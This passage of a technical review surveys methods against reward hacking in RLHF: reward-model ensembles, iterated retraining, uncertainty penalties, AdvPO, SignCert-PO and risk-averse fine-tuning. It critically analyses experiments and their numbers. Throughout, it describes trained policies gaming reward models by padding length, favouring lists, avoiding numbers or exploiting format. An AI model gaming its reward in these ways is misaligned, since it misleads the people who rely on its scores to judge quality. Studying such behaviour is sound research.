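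Pretraining five language models is far more expensive than fine-tuning one five times, and most developers start from a single pretrained model. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the cost of ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews this work and cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring heads on one shared model. But ensembles whose members all start from the same pretrained model have the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in fine-tuning ensembles.

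### Errors that every member shares

Some errors persisted even when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning with the 770-million-parameter reward models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. This happened with three of the five individual reward models and with their average.

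People had shown no overall preference for lists in the comparisons, so such a large increase in lists is very unlikely to reflect their preferences. A list isn't necessarily a bad answer, and some users may like them. Penalizing disagreement within the ensemble does little to discourage lists, because most of its members reward them.

The other tasks had similar problems. Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward was consistency with the source, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer chances to get a number wrong. All the reward models produced this behavior, and ensembles improved results only slightly on this task.

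In the Reddit comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the reward models evidently all extended that preference to much longer summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues explain such shared errors with earlier findings about ensembles. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the result. Far from the training data, they often extrapolate in the same direction, so the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty. Optimization moves the policy into those regions. Adding more members of the same kind wouldn't help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a guarantee for averaging, but it doesn't apply here because it requires the reward models to be right on average.

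### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization for best-of-n, and that adding a small KL penalty eliminates what is left for PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains. Their experiments differ in several ways that affect the answer.

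| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold model, with some labels flipped at random | People for two tasks' preference data; existing entailment data for the third |
| Largest proxy | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Differences between members | Scoring-layer weights and data order | Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed |
| Main evaluator | The gold model that produced the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same data as the proxies |
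| Further checks | Sample answers | A separate AI judge, plus measurements of length, lists, copying and numbers |

Scale probably isn't the reason. Larger proxies usually overoptimize less, yet the paper with the larger proxies is the more pessimistic one.

Noise is a better explanation. A flipped label is an isolated mistake, the kind of error that ensembles handle best. Two reward models may overfit to different flips, or to the same flips in different ways, and averaging removes much of the resulting error. Human labels contain isolated mistakes too, but they also contain patterns, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, that every model in the ensemble learns. Coste and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels to 35% and found that ensembles still helped, but flipping more labels at random doesn't create such shared patterns.

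The choice of evaluator matters at least as much. Coste and colleagues define quality as the gold model's score, so if that model overrates long answers, a policy that exploits this appears to improve. The main evaluator in the other paper has a related weakness, because it was trained on the same data as the proxies and may have the same faults.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second evaluator, Google's PaLM 2 language model, which had not been trained on the preference data. They used it to compare responses from the trained and untrained policies in both orders, sampling eight verdicts per order and taking the majority. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, but this evaluation revealed more reward hacking than the main one, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same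 preference data can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

The two conclusions are compatible. Coste and colleagues show that a cautious ensemble can remove most of the damage from errors that vary between reward models, while Eisenstein and colleagues show that other errors vary too little for an ensemble to detect. Since real preference data probably contain both kinds, Eisenstein and colleagues' more cautious conclusion is the better guide for developers.

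### Combining reward models over repeated rounds

Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training and left open whether ensembles would still help when developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (May 2025) partly answers this question. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

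Each round produced one proxy, so by the fourth round there were four. The policy could train on the latest proxy alone, on the mean or minimum of all four scores, or on a single model made by averaging the proxies' weights. These ensembles differ from the earlier ones because each member learned from a different policy's responses.

With proxies built from a 70-million-parameter language model, the mean of all proxies was not significantly better than the latest proxy alone. Averaging the weights gave similar results, differing only at moderate KL divergences. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and the minimum both improved substantially. By the fourth round, they came close to the most effective method, which was to train one new proxy on the labels from all rounds.

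Fresh labels seem to have mattered more than how the researchers combined the proxies. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL divergences even when the policy trained on only the latest proxy, provided each round started again from the original policy. Older proxies may add little because they were trained on responses that the current policy no longer produces. Pooling the labels avoids this problem but gives the new proxy up to four times as much data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the older labels help in themselves or only by adding data.

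Retraining the reward model did not repair a policy that had overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the proxies were better by then. The researchers attribute this to the policy's loss of variety during long training, which leaves it few distinct responses to learn from. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point worked better, but did not rescue the worst runs. Caution is therefore most valuable early in training, before the policy loses its variety.

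The average gold score also may not show the whole problem. The researchers rescaled the proxy and gold scores to have the same mean and variance, then compared their whole distributions. The distributions first became more similar during training, but moved apart again at high KL divergences in every round. This can happen even when the average scores stay close, for example if the proxy is wrong mainly about the responses it rates highest.

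### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Eisenstein and colleagues suggested looking for uncertainty estimates that depend directly on how far a response is from the training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested one such estimate for best-of-n. They adapted it from curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where a network's predictions are poor. Their method, which they call caution, penalizes responses for which the predictions are poor.

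The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal features at one layer for a large number of ordinary responses.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those features.
3. For each new response, measure the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests that the response is unlike those the second network learned from.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, and return the response with the highest result.

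The ordinary responses come from the policy, so the method needs prompts but no human labels. These responses stand in for the reward model's training data, though that data may look quite different. Scoring a response this way takes about as much computation as running the reward model, since both use the same features.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write up to 512 responses per question. They didn't need a gold model because the questions had known answers. They trained the second network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best value of n for each method and then at n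 = 512.

| Score used | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by almost 8 points as n increased from its best value to 512. Subtracting the penalty reduced the drop to 1.5 points and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. Both are relative changes calculated from the new method's peak accuracy. In percentage points, the improvement is 3.3 from peak to peak and 9.6, still a large effect, when both methods use 512 responses. Yu and colleagues also say that accuracy keeps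 improving as n grows, which doesn't quite match the 1.5-point drop in their table.

On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward worked best. On BigBench-Hard with 512 responses, the penalty alone gave twice the accuracy of the combined score. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is unreliable on these harder problems, so including its score lowers accuracy. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward to the penalty improved accuracy by only about 1 point.

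Most of the gain came from choosing typical responses regardless of their reward. This complicates the case for pessimism, which rests on the idea of relying on the reward model except where it is uncertain. If a model answers a question correctly more often than not, its typical responses will tend to be right. A majority vote over the 512 final answers also favours typical responses and needs no reward model, so it would be a useful comparison.

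Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer on a separate line in a fixed format. In one of the paper's examples, a long, incorrect solution that lacked this line ranked first out of 1,000 responses under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct solution that followed the format rose from 976th to first. If the checker reads the answer from the required line, a penalty on unusual formatting would improve measured accuracy even if it didn't select better reasoning. Many BigBench-Hard questions have only a few possible answers, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the reward model often selected responses without a readable answer.

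The choice of features mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the second network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. Larger prediction networks also did worse, even though they predicted the features more accurately. According to Yu and colleagues, they became good at predicting the features of unusual responses as well, so their errors, which serve as the uncertainty estimate, no longer identified these responses.

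These results apply to best-of-n, in which the model that writes the responses stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves away from the responses that the second network was trained on, so the penalty might discourage good changes along with bad ones, much as a KL penalty does. Retraining the network on the new policy's responses would avoid this, but it would also lower the penalty on exploits once the policy produced them regularly.

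### What a gold score can't reveal

The main advantage of these experiments is their ability to establish cause and effect. If two runs use the same policy, prompts and proxies and differ only in how they combine the scores, any consistent difference in the results comes from the combination rule. Researchers can also check every stage of optimization, which would be impractical with human judges.

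However, the causal conclusion applies to the gold score, and true quality may behave differently. Suppose, for example, that the gold score is true quality plus an error, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a second error. If true quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score by 0.67 points on average, but true quality by only 0.33.

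If we replace the proxy with the average of five proxies whose own errors are independent, each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score by 0.91 points and true quality by 0.45. The experiment would correctly show that averaging helps, but it would also make the proxy look almost perfect, when less than half of the apparent gain is real. Averaging can't remove the gold model's error, because all five proxies learned it from the labels. The actual damage could be worse than in this example, where true quality never falls.

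A high gold score gives little indication of whether the details in a policy's answers are right. Coste and colleagues asked for the closest airport to Seattle, Washington. Four responses from policies trained with the cautious ensembles all named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, but put it about 11, 24, 43 and 70 miles away. These policies were among those with the highest gold scores. The errors don't count against ensembles in particular, because a 1.4-billion-parameter policy may not have learned the distance.

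A second evaluator with different training data can expose some of these errors, as PaLM 2 did, though both AI judges may still favour fluent or confident answers. Checking against known answers avoids this problem in mathematics, but it can't measure tone, helpfulness or the quality of a summary. Human judgements of responses sampled from several stages of training would be the most direct check on whether the gold score still tracks quality.

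These experiments also leave open whether the findings hold for larger models. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, and the two studies that compared ensemble rules most thoroughly date from 2023. The 2025 experiment on repeated rounds used even smaller models. Its results suggest that combining reward models becomes more useful as they grow from 70 to 160 million parameters, but this range is too narrow to predict what would happen with models hundreds of times larger.

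A gold model also gives every response a single score, as if all users agreed. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a cautious objective leads to better answers for a dissatisfied minority or merely steers the policy away from answers that some people would value.

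## Policies trained with a penalty for reward uncertainty

The most practical way to test a method that guards against reward errors is to train a policy with it and have people, or a strong language model, compare the responses with those of a policy trained without it. Few studies have done this. Some methods subtract the uncertainty from the reward, while others use it to change how far, or in which direction, each reward moves the policy.

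### Penalizing one response at a time

Coste and colleagues penalized disagreement among several full reward models, which requires keeping all of them in memory during training. To avoid this, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of small LoRA adapters. The adapters can end up too similar, so the training also encourages diversity among them.

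Zhai and colleagues also set up the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty to act independently. This is useful because both tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the two penalties aren't separated, an apparent benefit of estimating uncertainty may come from what amounts to a stronger KL penalty.

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* of Sun and colleagues also penalizes each response separately, though its learned spread needn't widen on unfamiliar text.

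Another option is to make the reward model itself pessimistic, by fine-tuning it to underestimate the reward for responses that a policy would be likely to exploit. Policy training then needs no separate penalty. These responses are hard to identify in advance, since a policy trained later may find others.

### One adversary for the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that penalizing every response separately is too pessimistic. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one reward model. It treats the score as φ · e, where e is the vector of last-layer features for a response and φ is a vector of weights, and it considers every φ within a certain distance of the fitted weights φ̂ to be plausible. An adversary picks the plausible φ that makes the policy look worst. The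 policy then maximizes

g · φ̂ − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

minus the usual KL penalty. Here g is the average of e over the policy's responses minus its average over a set of reference responses, such as the ones that annotators preferred. The constant b sets the size of the plausible region, and M summarizes the features in the reward model's training data. This has the same form as the pessimistic estimate of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, with the reference responses in place of their vector v.

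The important difference from a per-response penalty is that AdvPO's adversary must use one φ for everything the policy writes. Suppose the data don't show whether longer answers are better. A per-response penalty lowers the score of an unusually long answer as if length were bad, and of an unusually short one as if length were good. A single φ can't do both, so a policy whose answers vary in length but average the same length as the references is not penalized for length. A policy whose answers all grow longer receives the full penalty.

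Suppose there are two features, b = 1, and M is the identity matrix. If the policy's average has moved by 2 along the second feature and not at all along the first, the penalty is 2. The training formula that Zhang and colleagues derive then subtracts each response's second feature from its score. A response whose second feature is 3 loses 3 points, and one whose second feature is −1 gains 1 point because it counteracts the drift.

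Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's objective is less conservative than a per-response penalty, since errors can cancel between responses. This can also be a drawback. If half the policy's answers became padded and the other half became too short, the average length might not change, and AdvPO would then penalize neither half for its length.

AdvPO's M can also understate uncertainty because it adds up the features of every response in the training data, whereas the Bayesian last layer in *RewardUQ* adds up the differences between the two responses in each comparison. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons in which both responses have a value of 1 for some feature. These comparisons provide no information about whether that feature is good. With λ = 1, the formula in *RewardUQ* gives a response with only that feature an uncertainty of 1, while AdvPO's formula gives 0.07 (when b = 1).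 Subtracting reference responses helps with features that all responses share, but not with features, such as length, that vary more between prompts than within pairs.

### What GPT-4 and people preferred

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model for both the reward model and the policy. They trained the reward models on human preferences from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They compared responses to 200 HH-RLHF prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts conflicted or either was a tie, three people voted.

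The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

| Opponent | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Last-layer uncertainty, penalty per response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, penalty per response | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
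| Five LoRA adapters, penalty per response | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but much of its lead on TL;DR seems to come from the reference responses. It beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%, almost the same margin as over ordinary PPO. When PPO also had the reference responses, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55% to 39%.

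That comparison with PPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the adversary. AdvPO won 71 prompts and lost 50 on HH-RLHF, and won 55 and lost 39 on TL;DR. Either result alone could be due to chance, but two equally good policies would produce a gap as large as the combined 126 wins and 89 losses only about 1% of the time.

The results don't isolate the advantage of penalizing a whole region rather than each response separately. Both methods use last-layer uncertainty, but AdvPO also had reference responses and the per-response version apparently did not. Testing AdvPO without references against the per-response penalty would have isolated the effect.

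AdvPO may also have benefited from a better stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, a score that overoptimization inflates. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint where the reward was high and uncertainty was not continuing to rise. Applying the second rule to PPO might have closed part of the gap between the two methods without changing the training objective.

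The KL penalty was fixed at 0.05 in these runs, so the PPO baseline might have performed better with more tuning. GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to ignore length on HH-RLHF and to prefer concise summaries on TL;DR, but it may not have followed these instructions, and the main results include no comparison at equal length.

The policy trained with five LoRA adapters did worst of all AdvPO's opponents. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the adapters, one following Zhai and colleagues and one that varied only the random seeds, and reported the better one for each dataset. AdvPO beat this policy by a much larger margin than it beat PPO, which suggests that the penalty made the policy worse than having no penalty. But Zhang and colleagues were testing their own implementation of a rival method, and a poorly chosen penalty strength could have the same effect.

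### From rewards to advantages

More recent methods act at a later stage, when the training algorithm converts rewards into updates. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size.

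A single mistaken score can therefore affect the whole group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a reward model scores four responses to a request for a brief tip. It gives a good answer 8 points and a wordy, heavily formatted one 20. The group average is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets 1.66.

Their remedy, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling, uses the width of each response's prediction interval to estimate the noise variance n in its score. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's total variance, which leaves an estimate s² of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

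s² / (s² + n) × (reward − group average) / s

The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

In the example, the group's variance is about 44. If n is 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 25.75 and s² is 18.25. The wordy answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more, because the formula still uses the ordinary group average, which the wordy answer's score has raised. An average that gave less weight to noisy scores would fix this.

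The conversion from interval width to noise variance also appears to be wrong by a factor of four. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and so quadruples the variance.

How much either problem matters in practice is unknown, because Pan and colleagues report no policy training and list broader evaluation of online RLHF as future work.

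### Updates whose direction could flip

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do train policies. They focus on the sign of the advantage, because a wrong sign makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change for the sign to flip. The answer for response j is

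Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the response's reward minus the group average, h is its last-layer feature vector and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. (They use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The sign is fragile if the response's score is close to the average or its features are unusual for the group.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change to guard against. This moves the advantage towards zero by ε times the feature distance, and past zero if the advantage is smaller than that. With ε = 0.1:

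- an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 becomes 0.3;
- an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 10 becomes −0.5;
- an advantage of −0.05 at a distance of 2 becomes 0.15.

In the last case, a response that scored slightly below average becomes more likely. Subtracting uncertainty from the reward would never make a response more likely because of that response's own uncertainty. Ono and colleagues describe SignCert-PO as giving unreliable responses less weight, but also state that it reverses the update for a chosen share of each batch. In their main experiment with Pythia 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, a share of 40% worked best.

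SignCert-PO doesn't need the reward model's training data, which helps when developers use somebody else's reward model. But without that data, Δ can't reflect which features the data covered. Changing a weight that many comparisons determined counts the same as changing one that the data barely constrained. Even so, responses with a larger Δ were more likely to have an advantage with the same sign under a separate, stronger reward model.

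Ono and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR and on general instructions from AlpacaFarm. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, judged the policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the larger ones. In each case, the judge had also labelled the proxy's training data. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference answer.

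| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble penalty | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
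| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

BSPO is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses in the original data. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and helped most where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. Its lead over Dr. GRPO was 39 points with Pythia 1B, but only about 1 point with Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR.

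The result for Pythia 1B doesn't depend entirely on the judge that labelled the data. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model that had no part in training, ranked the five trained policies in the same order, but it preferred their summaries to the human ones much less often than the original judge did. It preferred SignCert-PO's summary 43.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for Dr. GRPO.

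Most of the improvement came from weighting by the size of the advantage rather than by feature distance. When Ono and colleagues removed the feature distance and based the weights on |A| alone, the win rate with Pythia 1B was 54.3%, which is 85% of the way from Dr. GRPO to the full method. A small advantage may mean that the reward model can't tell whether a response is better than the rest of the group, or that the response really is average. The experiment is therefore good evidence for discounting or reversing updates based on small score differences, but less evidence for this particular estimate of uncertainty.

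### Other ways to get the same gain

With Pythia 1B, early stopping would have closed most of the gap between Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% but finished at 21.0% after 2,000 steps, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. SignCert-PO led by about 6 points at their peaks, compared with 39 at the end of training. Stopping at the right time requires a trustworthy judge during training, which developers may not have, so a method that stays near its peak without one is still valuable.

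The KL penalty doesn't explain the gain with the smaller models, Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, because Ono and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for Dr. GRPO and used the best. They didn't repeat this search for the larger models. SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed with Pythia 1B when the penalty's strength was only 0.001. Length probably doesn't explain the gain on TL;DR, because summaries were limited to 53 or 63 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model.

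A better reward model can help as much as the guard, or more. The next table shows win rates on TL;DR as the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model increases from about 116,000. The SignCert-PO win rates are the best of six settings.

| Comparisons | Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 21.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
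| 5 times as many | 63.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 10 times as many | 55.3% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 20 times as many | 64.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

With Qwen2.5 1.5B, five times as much data raised the win rate by almost 28 points, while SignCert-PO added no more than 2 points at any amount of data. With Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO with five times as much data did slightly better than SignCert-PO with the original data. The extra labels were cheap because they came from an AI judge. Collecting half a million more human judgements would be very expensive.

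The last row also shows that with Pythia 1B and 20 times as many comparisons, every setting of SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues attribute the poor results at this point to a proxy that had overfitted its data. In the setting with the lowest win rate, 43.0%, the proxy agreed with the judge on 69% of comparisons between the policy's responses, compared with 60% under Dr. GRPO. Keeping a policy to responses that the reward model scores accurately evidently doesn't guarantee that the responses are good. These results come from single runs, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

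Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses also raised Dr. GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B, from 21.0% to 57.6%, close to SignCert-PO's 60.0%. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%, so their benefits overlapped almost completely.

A cheaper way to improve the reward is to send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge. The reward model would score every response, and the judge would check those whose advantage could easily change sign. If a training run produced 500,000 responses and 5% of them went to the judge, 25,000 verdicts would be needed. Zhang and colleagues used a similar arrangement to evaluate their policies, asking people to settle the cases on which GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts.

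Unlike a penalty, a second opinion from a judge can show that an unusual response is good. But it can correct only the errors that the uncertainty estimate detects. If all the members of an ensemble overrate lists, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, their scores will agree and the response will never be sent to the judge. A judge also can't resolve a case that is uncertain because people disagree, since it would only replace their divided opinions with its own preference.

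### Repetitions and negative results

AdvPO has had at least one independent test, by Ono and colleagues, who wrote their own version because they found no public code. Their results only partly support the original claims. AdvPO beat Dr. GRPO by 26 points with Pythia 1B and by about 5 with Pythia 2.8B. It made no difference with Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR and lost by 9 points with Qwen2.5 1.5B. On AlpacaFarm, it improved on Dr. GRPO with both models but was about level with the policy before reinforcement learning. The test isn't an exact replication, because it used smaller policies than the 2024 experiment and a different training algorithm.

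The ensemble penalty of Coste and colleagues did worse, finishing below Dr. GRPO in all four TL;DR settings and, with Pythia 1B, below the policy before reinforcement learning. In one example, the policy trained with this penalty wrote a summary of a post about dating that consists mostly of the word "help". The three reward models in the ensemble had only 410 million parameters each, but replacing them with three 1-billion-parameter models barely changed the win rate, from 6.1% to 5.9%.

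In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the variance penalty improved PPO. The algorithm, the models and the form of the penalty all differed, so the reason for the different results is unclear. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ono and colleagues trained a policy on the plain average of the ensemble's scores, so their results don't show whether the penalty did harm or the ensemble's scores were already poor.

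A 2024 experiment by Banerjee and Gopalan controlled the KL divergence directly. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews in at most 10 tokens. The reward and its variance came from 10 scoring heads on one shared model. They tuned the strength of their variance-weighted KL penalty so that their policies ended up as far from the original model as those trained with ordinary PPO. They trained 40 policies with each method and scored them with a reward model based on Llama 3.

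| Policy | Average score | Standard deviation across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Variance-aware PPO | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The variance-aware policies differed less from one another than the ordinary PPO policies did, as the theory predicts, but their average gain was only a fifth as large. Banerjee and Gopalan present this as a trade-off between risk and return. However, their theorem concerns the risk of ending up worse than the original model, and the ordinary policies appear to have done better on that measure. If the scores were roughly normal, about 39% of the variance-aware policies and 27% of the ordinary ones fell below the original model's score of 0.19. Fewer of the ordinary policies fell below it, despite their wider spread, because their average was much higher.

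None of these papers reports that a developer has used an uncertainty penalty to train a released model. Most of AdvPO's authors worked at ByteDance, and some of Pan's coauthors work at Xiaohongshu, another Chinese technology company, but both papers describe only research experiments. The largest policies in the comparisons had about 7 billion parameters. In a single run on TL;DR at that size, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 89.0%, compared with 87.3% for Dr. GRPO.

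## Policies and response selection aimed at disagreement and the worst outcomes

Some users can find a response terrible even when its score is accurate. Several methods therefore apply risk aversion to people's reactions or to rare harmful outputs, rather than to the reward model's errors.

### A reward model that measures its own success

In 2024, Dorka used QRM, the quantile regression model, to train two policies. Both started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. One policy maximized the mean of QRM's predicted distribution, while the other maximized exponential utility, which gives more weight to low rewards.

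The second policy finished with higher scores at the 5% to 25% quantiles and a similar mean. Dorka takes this as a sign that the policy writes fewer responses that people would find very poor, with no loss in average performance.

However, QRM supplied both the training signal and the measurement. The utility is an average computed from QRM's own quantile estimates, so training on it should raise the low estimates even if people would dislike just as many responses as before. For example, if QRM wrongly predicted that nobody minds a vague answer, a policy that learned to be vague would look safer on this test. Dorka didn't have people or a separate judge compare the two policies, so the run doesn't show that users would see fewer bad responses.

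The reported quantiles also seem to be averages over many responses, which can hide rare failures. If 95 of a policy's responses have a 5% quantile of 0.40 and the other five have a 5% quantile of 0, the average is 0.38. A policy whose responses all have a 5% quantile of 0.37 looks slightly worse, although it has no such failures.

### Training on the worst outputs

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, target rare failures more directly. They use an ordinary reward model that gives each response one score, and apply CVaR to the scores of all the policy's responses. In each training step, the policy completes a batch of prompts, and only the completions with the lowest rewards contribute to the update.

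Training starts with the whole batch, because the policy first needs examples of success, and then uses a steadily shrinking share of the worst completions. With a batch of 100 and a final share of 30%, the update uses all 100 completions at first and only the worst 30 at the end. In the settings that Chaudhary and colleagues compare, the share reaches its final value only after 95% of the training steps, so until then the policy trains with less risk aversion than stated.

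GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was trained to continue film reviews positively and to continue two sets of online text without toxicity. The table gives average scores from sentiment and toxicity classifiers on the hardest test prompts, where higher scores are better.

| Task | Before RL | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
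| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Over three training runs per method, the toxicity gains are at least five standard errors, while the gain on film reviews is only about two. In a single run, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on film reviews. Both models were old when the paper appeared.

The classifiers that scored the results apparently also supplied the reward, and a high score didn't always mean that the text made sense. One prompt says that a film was awful and its plot stupid, and ends with "The acting". The risk-averse policy continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This raised the score to 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF, but made the review contradict itself.

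The measured drawback was a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a fixed text less well, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Training on a smaller share of the batch raised both reward and perplexity.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse policy earned a higher average reward over all prompts than the ordinarily trained policy, although one would expect a lower one. No policy can beat one that maximizes the average, so ordinary training must not have reached the maximum. One possible explanation is that difficult prompts offer more room for improvement. The risk-averse policy may also have moved further from the reference model, which the main results don't rule out because they don't compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

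A developer who wants a different level of caution has to retrain the model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a single policy that takes the desired risk level as an input, which would let developers adjust caution after training.

### Constraining the distribution of harm

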